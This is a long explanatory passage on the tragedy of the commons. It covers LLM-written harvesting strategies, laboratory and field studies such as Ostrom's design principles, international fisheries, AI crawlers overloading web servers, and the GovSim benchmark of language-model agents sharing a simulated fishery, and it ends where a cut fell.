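Willis and colleagues attribute the result to group selection. Small random groups are more likely than large ones to consist entirely of Collective users. If those groups do much better than the rest, other users copy their members, even though Collective users do worse than Selfish ones within mixed groups.

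The commons rule shows how large these differences can be. Suppose that some members of a group of four defect in all 20 rounds and the others always hold back:

| Defectors in the group | Total for each user who holds back | Total for each defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 23 | 46 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | – | 4 |

Within any group, a defector earns twice as much as a user who holds back. But users compare themselves with the whole population. If half the population defects and groups form at random, users who hold back earn 16.4 on average and defectors earn 13.3, because a defector's own harvests help ruin the group's stock. In groups of 64, one user has little effect on the stock, so defectors earn about 12 and the others about 6.

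The calculation above may also explain a result that fits group selection less well. Willis and colleagues expected success through lucky groupings to matter less when users play more games per generation, because luck averages out. But raising the number of games from four to 16 hardly changed anything. In the calculation, holding back has a higher *average* payoff in small groups, so its success doesn't depend on luck. This only suggests an explanation, because the calculation uses much simpler strategies than the models wrote.

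### What the simulation leaves out

Willis and colleagues use "equilibria" to mean the states around which the copying process settles. A Nash equilibrium would also require that no other strategy earns more. In the 20-round commons with four or more users, the known last round rules out restraint, as it did in the token pool. In round 19, a user in a group of four with a full stock gains 2 units by defecting, which lowers the final harvest only from 4 units to about 3.4. By backward induction, self-interested users would empty the commons in round 1, and welfare would be 0% in groups of either size. The 91% welfare in small groups is therefore far above the equilibrium prediction, and reflects which strategies the models happened to write and how users copied them.

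The users also have only two possible harvests. In the token pool, users too impatient to sustain the best harvest could still sustain one slightly above it. Here they have no middle option, and a single round in which everyone defects destroys the resource permanently.

Users can't talk to one another, and because they are anonymous, they can't penalize individual defectors. According to the theory of hidden harvests, such penalties matter most in large groups. Many of the strategies also ignore information that is available. Willis and colleagues report that in the commons the models based their decisions mainly on the remaining stock, not on what others had done.

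The code can respond to events during a game, but nobody can rewrite it if something unexpected happens. Language models that choose each harvest as they go can reconsider, and might behave differently. Small changes in wording also mattered. For all three models, commons strategies written in response to the word "collective" were more like the Selfish strategies than the other Collective ones.

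The copying rule also ignores that real users may stay with a familiar product or find it costly to switch. Willis and colleagues present their results as a sign of possible risks and of differences between models, not as forecasts.

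## Laboratory experiments with people

Jorgenson and Papciak published the first laboratory experiment on a commons in 1981, and more than a hundred have followed. In a typical session, a few students sit at separate computers, choose their harvests in private and keep their earnings in cash. Experimenters set the payoffs, so they can calculate the equilibrium and the social optimum exactly, which nobody can do for a real fishery.

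### Eight people and a pool that refills

The best-known design comes from research that Walker, Gardner and Ostrom (1990) reported in *Rent dissipation in a limited-access common-pool resource* and in later papers. Eight people each get 10 tokens a round. A token in a safe use earns 5 cents, and a token in the common pool earns 23 − 0.25X cents, where X is the total that all eight put into the pool. Someone who puts in x tokens earns

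5(10 − x) + x(23 − 0.25X).

This game is the token pool from the earlier sections, with payoffs ten times as large and a safe alternative added. When the total X reaches 72 tokens, the pool pays no better than the safe alternative. The social optimum is a total of 36 tokens, or 4.5 each, which earns each person 40.5 cents a round more than the safe alternative alone. In equilibrium each person puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and earns only 16 cents extra a round. That is 40% of the extra earnings at the optimum, as the formula 4n/(n + 1)² predicts for eight users.

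In *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014) re-examined the results of six groups that played for 20 rounds, three with 10 tokens per person and three with 25. Without communication, both sets of groups moved towards the equilibrium total of 64 tokens, more quickly when players had fewer tokens. They mostly approached it from above, so people at first earned even less than the equilibrium predicts. *Communication in a Common Pool Resource Environment with Probalistic Destruction* also reports that totals without communication were generally above the equilibrium.

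Participants may have kept adding tokens as long as the pool paid better than the safe use, much as boats keep joining Gordon's fishery. That rule leads to a group total of 72 tokens. Copying the highest earner would lead to the same total, but participants couldn't tell who had earned the most because they saw only the group's total after each round.

A group can reach a total near 64 without each person choosing 8, and EconPort reports that individual choices did not follow the equilibrium prediction. This could persist because people had little to gain by switching. For example, if four people put in 6 tokens and the other four put in 10, the total is 64 and no one is playing a best reply, but no one could gain more than a quarter of a cent by switching.

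### Promises that nobody enforces

In another version, the groups played ten rounds in silence, then talked face to face before each of 15 more rounds. They could agree on anything, but each person still chose in private, and afterwards they saw only the total. Because the number of rounds was fixed and promises couldn't be enforced, theory predicts that talking changes nothing. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, disputed the common assumption that people can't make credible commitments without an outside enforcer.

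Groups with 10 tokens per person quickly reached nearly 100% of the optimal surplus, while those with 25 improved only to about 60%. People often kept their promises, and when the total was too high, they scolded the unknown culprit at the next meeting.

The results differ between 10 and 25 tokens even though the optimum and the equilibrium are the same in both. A cheat can do more damage with the bigger budget. If seven people keep to 4.5 tokens, an eighth with 10 tokens does best to put in all of them, which cuts each other person's surplus by 15%. An eighth with 25 tokens does best to put in about 20, which cuts it by 43%. The temptation in cash was no larger with 25 tokens, because the experimenters paid half as much per unit in those sessions. Cheating gained about 36 cents with 10 tokens and 31 cents with 25.

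Buckley and colleagues calculate what happens if only some people cooperate and the rest respond selfishly. With 10 tokens each, a coalition of six can hold back while the other two put in all their tokens, and the group still gets 95% of the optimal surplus. Holdouts could do much more damage with 25 tokens each, where the comparable coalition has five members and the group gets 48% of the optimal surplus.

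Talk was less effective in an experiment by some of the same researchers. Twelve people had 28 tokens each, and they talked in an online chat room. The optimum was 13 tokens each and the equilibrium 24. Totals converged on the equilibrium whether or not people could chat. The larger group, the larger budget and the lack of face-to-face contact could each explain this. Buckley and colleagues suspect that the way the experimenters presented the task also affected how people thought about it, and propose experiments to test this.

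### Fines

Ostrom and her colleagues also let people pay a fee to fine another participant, and people often did. A self-interested player would never do so in a game with a known end, because the fee is a certain loss and most of the benefit goes to others. Most of the fines went to people who had put in too much, but a few went to people who had been restrained, apparently as revenge. The fines raised what groups earned from the pool, but people spent so much on them that their net earnings fell.

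Groups did much better when they could first talk and then decide whether to have fines. Groups that chose their own system of fines earned 90% of the optimum even after subtracting the fines, which they rarely needed. Some of their success, however, may reflect the kind of group that could agree on a system.

Janssen and colleagues (2010) tested the same combination in groups of five who harvested a resource that regrew across a map. Fines alone did not increase the total harvest, but fines with communication did. Buckley and colleagues list no equilibrium or optimal harvest for this design, so the experiment can show which rules help but not how close people came to a predicted outcome.

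Rules imposed from outside can restrain people less than talking to each other does. In a study by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000), villagers in Colombia played in groups of eight and chose how much time to spend gathering from a forest. The optimum was one unit of time per person, and the equilibrium was six. After some rounds without any rule, people in five villages could talk to their group. In another five, the experimenters imposed the optimal limit and inspected each person with a probability of 1 in 16 per round. The villagers under the imposed rule gathered more than those who could talk. When inspections are this rare, a fine deters a self-interested user only if it is at least 16 times the gain from breaking the rule. The rule may also have made people feel less responsible for restraining themselves.

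### A pool that people can destroy

Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Probabilistic Destruction of Common-Pool Resources*, added a risk that heavy use would destroy the refilling pool and end the game. In one version, any use carried some risk, while in the other the pool was safe as long as total use stayed within a certain range.

To illustrate the second version, suppose that in the eight-person pool, totals up to 40 tokens are safe but any larger total X destroys the pool with probability X/200. A group that puts in 40 tokens gets 99% of the optimal surplus at no risk. A group that puts in 64 has a 32% chance of losing the pool each round, and only about one such group in seven would still have it after five rounds.

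When the equilibrium carried a considerable risk of destruction, every group in Walker and Gardner's experiment destroyed the pool, usually quickly. This fits the theory. The version with a safe range also had a safe, nearly optimal equilibrium, but groups did not settle there. Some came close for a while before they destroyed the pool.

Unlike the refilling pool, this design can therefore distinguish between two equilibria. In the safe one, as at the pond, the danger of losing the resource deters people from taking more. People still failed to coordinate on it, perhaps partly because beginners take too much at first. In the refilling pool they had 20 rounds to bring the total down, but here a few bad rounds at the start could end the game before anyone had learned much.

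### Racing for groundwater

A resource can also become more expensive to use as people use it. Herr, Gardner and Walker (1997), in *An Experimental Study of Time-Independent and Time-Dependent Externalities in the Commons*, used the example of a groundwater basin, where pumping lowers the water table and makes further pumping more expensive. *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, a working paper with the same design, explains the rules. Participants order tokens, and each token ordered raises the cost of the next by one cent. In one treatment the cost returns to its starting level after each round, while in the other it carries over. Everyone knows there are at most ten rounds.

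| | Optimal order per person | Equilibrium order per person | Equilibrium earnings, share of optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost resets, 2 users | 17 a round | 21 a round | 94% |
| Cost resets, 5 users | 11 a round | 16 a round | 79% |
| Cost carries over, 2 users | 6 a round | 34, then 16, then 8, and none by round 7 | 76% |

(The figure of 16 for five users follows from the payoffs in the working paper.)

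When costs carry over between rounds, total use is similar in equilibrium (a little over 60 tokens per person) and at the optimum (60), but in equilibrium users order too much too early. A token is worth less to a user who already has many in that round, so both users would do better to spread their orders out. They don't because each wants to pump the water near the surface, which costs less, before the other does.

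The theory predicted earnings better when the cost carried over from round to round, although that problem is much harder to solve. Average earnings in that case came close to the 76% that the equilibrium predicts. When the cost reset each round, people earned much less than predicted, especially in inexperienced groups of five. Students from honours courses did no better at first. Earnings rose with experience in both cases, but more when the cost reset.

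One reason for caution is that people can make larger mistakes without falling below 76% than without falling below 94%. Average earnings also don't show whether people raced in the predicted pattern, because other ways of pumping too early can reduce earnings by the same amount. The design also can't test whether the threat of retaliation matters, because with a known last round, the equilibrium order in each round depends only on the current cost and the number of rounds left.

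*Mitigating the Tragedy of the Commons through Cooperation* (Mason and Phillips, 1997) studied markets of two to five firms played by participants. Firms that met repeatedly tended to cooperate and harvest less. This restraint could raise the number of firms that was best for society when harvesting affected others only within the same period, but not when it also affected later periods. Participants rarely drove the resource to extinction, even from a low initial stock. This contrasts sharply with Walker and Gardner's result, but their groups were larger and could lose everything in a single unlucky round.

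### Following the stock

Many experiments with regrowth use a simpler rule, which researchers call a request game. Everyone asks for an amount, and if the requests add up to no more than the pool holds, everyone gets what they asked for. Otherwise nobody gets anything. With 100 units and five people, requests of 20 each are an equilibrium, because if anyone asked for 21, everyone would get nothing. Many unequal divisions are also equilibria. Since the efficient outcome is an equilibrium of a single round, success shows that people can coordinate, but not that they can resist a temptation to take more. With regrowth, that temptation returns, because requests that fit within today's pool can still leave too little to grow back.

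In an experiment by Pavitt and colleagues (2005), whatever people left in the pool grew by either 20% or 50% per round. The largest sustainable harvest was thus a sixth of the full pool at the slower rate and a third at the faster one. Groups with faster regrowth earned more relative to this benchmark and shared the harvest more equally. In Hannesson's theoretical fishery, faster growth also allows more users to cooperate.

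Osés-Eraso, Udina and Viladrich-Grau (2008) compared scarce and abundant resources over 20 periods. The student participants harvested less when the resource was scarce. Their behaviour was well described by a rule of taking as much as possible while making the resource last all 20 periods. This rule depends on the stock and the time left rather than on individuals' past actions. Participants applied it imperfectly, though, and abundant resources were no more likely to survive than scarce ones.

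Farmers in rural Colombia reacted differently to scarcity. Blanco, Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas (2015) reduced the pool while a group was playing. Moderate cuts had no significant effect. After a large and lasting cut, people began to take more, but the increase became statistically significant only after more than ten rounds. The two studies differ in their participants and in whether the same people experienced both conditions, so it is hard to say which difference explains the results. Uncertainty about the size of the resource more consistently leads people to take more.

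Tasneem, Engle-Warnick and Benchekroun (2017) chose a game with several equilibria, in which pairs harvested a regrowing resource in continuous time. Different pairs ended up with different long-run stocks. Some pairs used simple rules of thumb and kept the stock about as high as in the best equilibrium. These results are consistent with Dockner and Sorger's theory, in which the payoffs and regrowth alone do not determine the outcome.

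It is harder to establish whether people respond to threats. De Luca, Sekeris and Spengler, in *Can Violence Harm Cooperation?*, designed a game in which the threat of punishment could sustain restraint, and then gave participants the option of seizing the resource at a cost. In theory, this option makes the threat no longer credible. As predicted, people held back less in the early stages when they had the option. But people who never thought about punishment would also have reason to hold back less, because saving a resource makes less sense if somebody may seize it later.

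### Why patience is not enough

In the laboratory, experimenters usually create a discount factor of 0.9, say, by giving the game a 90% chance of continuing after each round.

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many experiments with the repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). People cooperated more when the discount factor was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but this did not guarantee that most people would cooperate. Cooperation became common only when it was a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the other player would do.

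This second condition concerns strategic risk, the risk of limiting one's harvest while others don't. The critical discount factor doesn't include this risk, because it is calculated as if everyone else already follows the trigger strategy. In a commons the risk grows with the number of users, since one violation is enough to end restraint.

The token pool without a safe use shows by how much. Suppose each user chooses between two plans: the trigger strategy, or always taking the single-round equilibrium harvest. Each of the others independently follows the trigger strategy with probability q. If all n − 1 of them do, which happens with probability q^(n−1), holding back brings the benefits of long-run restraint. If even one does not, it brings only a loss in the first round. Working through the payoffs, the trigger strategy is the better plan when

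n × q^(n−1) × d/(1 − d) > 1 + (n − 1)q,

where d is the discount factor. The table gives the smallest q that satisfies this.

| Users | Confidence needed in each other user, d = 0.75 | Confidence needed in each other user, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 62% | 39% |
| 8 | 84% | 70% |
| 10 | 87% | 76% |

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is an equilibrium for all four group sizes. But with two users, restraint is worth the risk if each sees at least a 6% chance that the other will cooperate, while in a group of ten, each user needs to be at least 76% sure of each of the other nine. A more forgiving strategy would lower these thresholds, because one user's failure to cooperate would no longer end all restraint.

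Strategic risk may also explain why meeting face to face helps so much, since talking can raise q even though it doesn't change anyone's payoffs. But a higher q can't fully explain the restraint in the eight-person pool, because purely self-interested players would not hold back in a game with a fixed number of rounds, however much they trusted one another. Some of those participants must have cared about keeping their word, or expected that others did.

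Direct evidence on group size is weaker than the table suggests. Allison and Messick (1985) found that groups of three kept a resource going longer than groups of six, although the difference shrank with experience. But of seven experiments up to 2021 that varied group size, five found no significant effect. Nearly all used groups of fewer than ten, and several used request games, in which a single round already has an efficient equilibrium.

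### Small groups, short sessions

Laboratory experiments are good for isolating causes. People who met before each round faced the same payoffs as those who stayed silent for all 20 rounds, so the payoffs can't explain the difference between them. But the comparison includes only ten groups that talked and six that didn't. Because the eight people in a group react to the same total, their choices aren't independent, and each group is closer to one observation than to eight.

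An hour-long experiment is too short to test what theory predicts for very patient users. A game with a 90% chance of continuing after each round lasts ten rounds on average, and one with a 99% chance lasts a hundred. In Hannesson's slow-growing fishery, 15 users can sustain the optimum only at a discount factor of about 0.99, which corresponds to about a 99% chance of continuing. Experiments with small groups also can't test the theory of hidden harvests, whose strongest predictions concern hundreds or thousands of users.

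The stakes are small too. In the groundwater game with carried-over costs, each person would earn $2.34 more over ten rounds at the optimum than at the equilibrium. A student may give that up out of politeness or not notice it, while a fisherman with a loan on his boat has much more to lose.

The use of students seems to be a less serious problem. Cardenas ran versions of the eight-person game with more than 200 forest users in Colombian villages, and the results with and without communication were broadly similar to those with students. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2008) studied fishermen who share a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with larger holes at work, which let young fish escape and breed. The game thus measured something that affects how people fish, but it could not show whether enough fishermen used such nets to preserve the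 stock.

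## Field evidence from fisheries, irrigation and web servers

People who share a pasture for generations can change the rules for using it, which laboratory participants usually cannot do. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, used cases of this kind to argue that collapse is not inevitable. She pointed out that some communities have governed a commons themselves for centuries, whereas many writers who accepted Hardin's argument had concluded that only the state or private owners could save a shared resource. She also argued that neither state control nor private ownership succeeds everywhere. One chapter of her book covers failures of community governance, including fisheries in Turkey and Sri Lanka.

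### Cows in Törbel

The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. The villagers own their fields and gardens privately but share the forests and the summer pasture, called the alp. In 1483 villagers formed an association to regulate the shared land. A rule from 1517, still in force when Netting wrote, prohibited anyone from sending more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter.

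An extra cow in Törbel still eats grass that other people's cows would have eaten, as in Lloyd's argument. But its owner also needs enough hay to feed it, so villagers can't keep adding animals.

Checking how many cows each family sends to the alp takes little extra work, because the cows all go up together and somebody has to count them anyway to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fines families who exceed their limit and keeps half of each fine. Outsiders who buy land in the village don't acquire a right to the alp. For timber, the forester marks the trees, and teams of households fell them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. The households then draw lots for the piles, so nobody gains by making one pile bigger than the rest.

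Netting found that the land had stayed productive for centuries. The rules may not be the only reason, because late marriage and emigration also kept the population down. Later research by Haller and others describes similar organisations that have managed Swiss pastures and forests for several centuries. Ostrom notes that Swiss alpine pastures are rarely overused, and that overuse sometimes occurred where several villages shared a pasture without common rules.

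### Water in Valencia

Near the Spanish city of Valencia, eight main canals carry water from the river Turia to 16,000 hectares of small farms. Eighty-four farmers on two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve formal rules, some of which were already old. When water is short, as it usually is, it reaches the farms in a fixed order. Each farmer takes as much as his crops need, without wasting any, and then the next one opens his gate. A farmer who isn't ready loses his turn. In a severe drought, officials give priority to the crops that need water most.

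The next farmer in line is waiting by the canal, so he can watch the others with almost no effort. Guards also patrol, supervised by an official the farmers elect. Disputes go to a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which meets every Thursday outside the cathedral. The elected officials of seven canals hear each case without lawyers and decide it on the spot. The official whose own canal is involved takes no part.

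Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or 25,000 in all. The books record about 200 such thefts a year, or 0.8% of the chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would be only 3.2%.

The fines were a few pennies at most, but stolen water could save a whole crop in a dry season. A farmer who cared only about money would often have gained by stealing and paying the fine. Something else must have held people back, such as embarrassment in front of neighbours, fear of a heavier penalty next time, fear that others would start stealing too, or a sense of duty. Historians cannot tell from the fine books which of these motives mattered.

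### Ostrom's design principles

The detailed rules of long-lived commons differ widely. Farmers in Alicante, who have a dam to store water, buy it by the hour at a Sunday auction, while in Valencia the right to water belongs to the land. Ostrom therefore looked for more general features that such commons share. She proposed eight "design principles", which she called speculative. Each has a counterpart in the theory of harvesting games:

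| Design principle | Condition in the theory |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | A limited number of users, so that newcomers can't take what others leave |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A harvest limit that matches regrowth, and restraint that pays for every user |
| Users can help change the rules | A way to settle on one of many possible equilibria |
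| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Observation of individual harvests |
| Graduated sanctions, which start low and rise | Punishment that deters cheating but doesn't end cooperation after one mistake |
| Quick, cheap ways to resolve conflicts | Agreement on whether somebody broke the rules |
| Governments don't challenge the users' right to organise | Punishments that outsiders don't overturn |
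| For large systems, small groups nested within larger ones | Groups small enough for one user's harvest to show up in the total |

A group that closes its boundaries to outsiders also needs rules about how much its members may take, as Ostrom says. Four users who keep everyone else out of the token pool still waste 36% of what it could earn them.

Ostrom criticises models of trigger strategies, including work by Lewis and Cowens on the fish war, for assuming that everyone already knows what the others did. In her cases, people have to hire guards or spend their own time watching to find out. That creates a second problem, because the person who keeps watch does the work while everybody benefits. Part of her answer is that rules can make watching take almost no extra effort, as in Valencia, or reward it, as in Törbel. She also points out that even finding no violations is useful to people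 who will obey a rule only if most others do, because they need to know whether the others are obeying it.

Graduated sanctions are much more lenient than the permanent retaliation of the simplest trigger strategy. Castellón's guards recorded more than one violation a day, so permanent retaliation would have ended cooperation almost at once. Leniency also makes sense when people break a rule for an understandable reason. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the closed commons. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school, although the worst offenders in such villages could be banished.

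Unlike Green and Porter's price wars, which hurt every firm, a fine hurts only the person who pays it and benefits whoever receives it, so a village can impose small fines often with little harm to the group as a whole.

### Do the principles distinguish success from failure?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that bear on the principles and drew 77 cases from the detailed ones. They recorded whether each case succeeded or failed and whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the original study was unclear. They also split three of the principles in two. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

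| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 94% of 33 | 27% of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 85% of 26 | 56% of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 100% of 20 | 50% of 10 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 92% of 12 | 10% of 10 |
| Users help change the rules | 77% of 26 | 30% of 23 |
| Monitors present | 91% of 35 | 36% of 28 |
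| Monitors are users or answer to them | 93% of 29 | 11% of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 76% of 17 | 37% of 19 |
| Conflict resolution | 93% of 28 | 57% of 14 |
| Right to organise | 90% of 31 | 65% of 20 |
| Nested groups | 87% of 31 | 65% of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but nested groups. Cox and colleagues also report a correlation between each principle and success, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. It is 0.79 for accountable monitors, 0.59 for the mere presence of monitors and 0.26 for nested groups. (Their printed values for the two halves of the second principle don't match their own counts, which give 0.63 for local fit and 0.82 for proportional costs.)

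These correlations don't prove that the principles cause success. One of the reviewed studies, on 95 community forests in India, found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition, and concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is in trouble. Success could also make some principles easier to follow, since a village with a healthy forest has more money for monitoring and less to quarrel about.

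Critics mostly object that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, have no fixed borders and negotiate access to overlapping zones as needed. A study of water management in western Zimbabwe found that villagers would rather spend time reaching consensus than impose penalties. Most empirical studies supported the principles, but theoretical papers generally did not.

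### The trouble with studying survivors

Ostrom chose Törbel, Valencia and similar cases because they had lasted, but a feature that all survivors share may be just as common among commons that failed. In the table, accountable monitors distinguish successes from failures better than conflict resolution does, which studying only successes would not reveal. Each was present in 93% of the successes, but 57% of the failures had ways to resolve conflicts and only 11% had accountable monitors.

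Later in her book, Ostrom compared commons that had survived with ones that had failed, and Cox and colleagues included failures from the start. Their cases are still not a random sample, because researchers choose places that interest them, and a village whose irrigation system broke down in 1500 is less likely to have left records of its fines. The share of successes among the 77 cases is therefore weak evidence of how often real commons succeed.

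### Fish that cross borders

International fisheries allow a test that isn't limited to cases that survived. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (2007 working paper, journal version 2009), McWhinnie tested whether fish stocks are in worse condition when more countries share them. She used the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's ratings for 1994 and 2002, which run from "underexploited" to "depleted". The ratings cover 208 combinations of species and ocean region that make up almost 40% of the world's marine catch by volume. She counted the countries in whose waters boats caught each stock, and found between one and 28.

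Her statistical model, an ordered probit, estimates how the probability of each rating changes with the number of countries, accounting for the fish's price, how slowly the stock doubles, the climate, and the countries' incomes and interest rates. The table compares shared stocks with an otherwise average stock in one country's waters.

| Countries sharing the stock | Increase in the chance of overexploitation | Increase in the chance of depletion |
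|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% |
| 10 | 56% | 136% |

These are relative increases. If a stock in one country's waters had a 5% chance of depletion, sharing it among ten countries would raise that chance to about 12%.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In a simpler model that omits the link between two ratings of the same stock, the estimated coefficient is about half as large. When McWhinnie compared each stock only with itself over time, the effect was not statistically significant. The evidence comes mainly from differences between stocks, and fish that range through many countries' waters may differ from others in ways the model does not account for. Countries might also stop fishing a stock once it is depleted, but that would make the effect look smaller than it is. Surprisingly, stocks that boats also caught on the high seas, where any country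 may fish, were in better condition, perhaps because those waters are far from shore.

In *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, Salenius (2021) studied almost 1,300 shared stocks and again found that those harvested by more countries were more likely to be overexploited or collapsed. He inferred the condition of these stocks from catches, which can also fall because of a strict quota. But in a smaller set of stocks where the amount of fish had been estimated directly, those harvested by more countries also had fewer fish.

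Both findings are equally consistent with the fish war model, in which users respond only to the stock, and with the theory of retaliation, so neither study shows which one explains the overfishing.

### A season of shrimp

In *The dynamic efficiency costs of common-pool resource exploitation*, Huang and Smith (2014) studied individual fishermen instead of countries, using six years of records from North Carolina's shrimp fishery. The records included when each vessel went out, what it caught, the price of its catch and the equipment it used, along with the weather and the cost of fuel (UConn Today, *Fisheries Management Study Casts Aside Conventional Wisdom*, 2014).

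Huang and Smith modelled the season as a game in which each fisherman decides whether to go out, given the stock and what the others do. They estimated the costs and profits that would make the fishermen's observed choices sensible. With those estimates, they could calculate how a planner would spread the same fishing over the season.

The study found that shrimp fishermen fished harder early in the season than a planner would want. Theory likewise predicted that people in the groundwater experiment would pump too early. Crowding raised the cost of fishing at the time, but it also discouraged some trips, which left more shrimp for later and partly offset the overfishing.

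Smith told Duke Today (2014) that better timing could raise yearly revenue by 20% in some cases, and that profits could rise by up to 49% on average under perfect conditions. If so, the fishermen were earning about two-thirds of the possible profit, whereas the fleet in Gordon's open-access model earns no profit. Closing the fishery for part of the season, the traditional remedy, raised revenue by only 2%.

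The estimate of lost profit assumes that the fishermen were in equilibrium, each responding to the others about as well as they could, but the study does not test this. If some went out from habit, the model's estimates of their costs would be wrong, and the calculated loss could be too high or too low.

### Crawlers and shared servers

Automated programs now also compete for some shared resources. AI crawlers download web pages in bulk, often to train language models or to help them answer questions. Every request uses some of a server's time and bandwidth.

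The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the requests that took the most resources to serve. People mostly read popular pages, which the foundation can serve from nearby copies using few resources, while crawlers also fetch pages that hardly anyone reads. Drew DeVault, the founder of the small code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he spent between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week fending off crawlers. The site was also having dozens of short outages a week.

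An overloaded public server meets both parts of the definition of a commons. Time used on one request is not available for another, and it is hard to keep crawlers out of a site that is open to everyone. Many sites publish a file listing pages that crawlers should not visit, but a crawler's operator can ignore it or disguise the program as an ordinary browser. The pages themselves are not a commons in this sense, because copying an article leaves it there for the next reader. Nor is a server with capacity to spare, because one person's use takes almost nothing from others.

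Server capacity is available again as soon as the requests stop, just as the token pool refills before every round. The money and patience of the people who run the site recover more slowly, if at all. One could treat their willingness to keep the site open as a stock that heavy crawling depletes, but nobody has established a growth law for it like Schaefer's for fish, so calculating a sustainable yield would be premature.

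A server also has an owner, who can change the terms of access without waiting for the crawlers' operators to agree. Some sites have installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small calculation before the page loads. If each calculation takes one second, a person who opens 20 pages loses at most 20 seconds, while a crawler that has to solve one for each of 10 million pages needs about 116 days of computing time. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, began testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

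Such measures draw a boundary around the users, as Ostrom's first principle recommends. Charging also requires the site to know who operates each crawler, and operators who disguise their crawlers can avoid paying. Requiring everyone to log in would make evasion harder, but it would also turn away casual readers.

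## How to test whether a group of AI agents is in a sustainable equilibrium

Huang and Smith had to assume that North Carolina's shrimp fishermen were in equilibrium, because nobody can replace one fisherman with someone who calculates better and then rerun the season. Researchers can do this with AI agents in a simulated fishery, and they know the payoffs and the regrowth law exactly because they write the rules.

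In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built such a fishery, called GovSim, for agents that each use a large language model to read the situation and choose what to do. Five agents share a lake that starts at its capacity of 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every agent privately asks for between 0 and 100 tonnes. The fish left in the lake double by the next month, up to the lake's capacity. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses permanently. After each harvest, a moderator announces what everyone caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. The simulation stops after twelve months.

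The agents can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely, because the 50 tonnes they leave double to 100. GovSim's pasture and polluted river follow the same arithmetic as the lake.

### Survival, efficiency and deviation gain

Piatti and colleagues report that only the most capable models reached a "sustainable equilibrium", by which they mean that the resource lasted. But a resource can last without the agents being in a Nash equilibrium. It helps to ask three separate questions:

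- Does the stock persist?
- How close do the agents' earnings come to the social optimum?
- Could one agent earn more by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs?

The most that an agent could add in this way is its deviation gain. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's deviation gain is zero.

The table gives the answers to these questions for three simple groups, assuming that the agents know fishing ends after month twelve and that each wants to maximize its own total catch.

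| What all five agents do | Does the lake survive? | Group's catch, share of the optimum | Deviation gain, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 2 tonnes | Yes | 18% | 530 |
| Always take 10 tonnes | Yes | 92% | 50 |
| Always ask for everything | No | 15% | 0 |

The optimum is 650 tonnes: 50 a month for eleven months, then the whole lake. (GovSim's own efficiency score compares the catch with 12 × 50 = 600 tonnes and cannot exceed 100%, so it gives no credit for the last 50.)

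Agents who always take 10 tonnes a month catch 120 each over twelve months. If four of them do this whatever happens, the fifth can catch the most, 170 tonnes, by taking 10 a month for eleven months and 60 in the last. The group is close to the optimum, but it is not in equilibrium. The agents who take 2 tonnes a month keep the lake just as full, but one of them could catch 554 tonnes instead of 24. The agents who ask for everything empty the lake in the first month and get about 20 tonnes each. None of them gains by asking for less, because the others would take whatever it left.

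Piatti and colleagues measure how long the resource lasts, how much the agents catch, how equally they share it and how often they overuse it. These measures cover the first two questions but not the third.

### What the comparison requires

An equilibrium belongs to a particular game, so a researcher has to settle several details before comparing agents with one.

In GovSim's prompt, each agent earns 1,000 dollars per tonne and has the goal of optimising its own income. But a model may also care about the other agents, and then taking 10 tonnes could be its best choice even when it could catch more. The deviation gain in tonnes would still matter to an owner considering a switch to a greedier model.

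The simulation ends after twelve months, but the prompt mentions only income "in the long run over many months". The agents therefore can't reason backwards from month twelve, and a benchmark calculated that way relies on a date they weren't given. The prompt doesn't give a discount factor either. A researcher could supply one as laboratory experimenters do, by giving the game a fixed chance of continuing after each month.

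*Information.* By default the agents learn what each of the others caught. GovSim can also keep this hidden.

If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, GovSim gives out the fish one unit at a time to randomly chosen agents until none are left, and no agent gets more than it asked for. The rules in the prompt don't explain this. In the laboratory request games, nobody gets anything when requests exceed the stock. Under that rule, everyone asking for everything would still be an equilibrium, but each agent would get nothing instead of 20 tonnes.

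### If the agents know the last month

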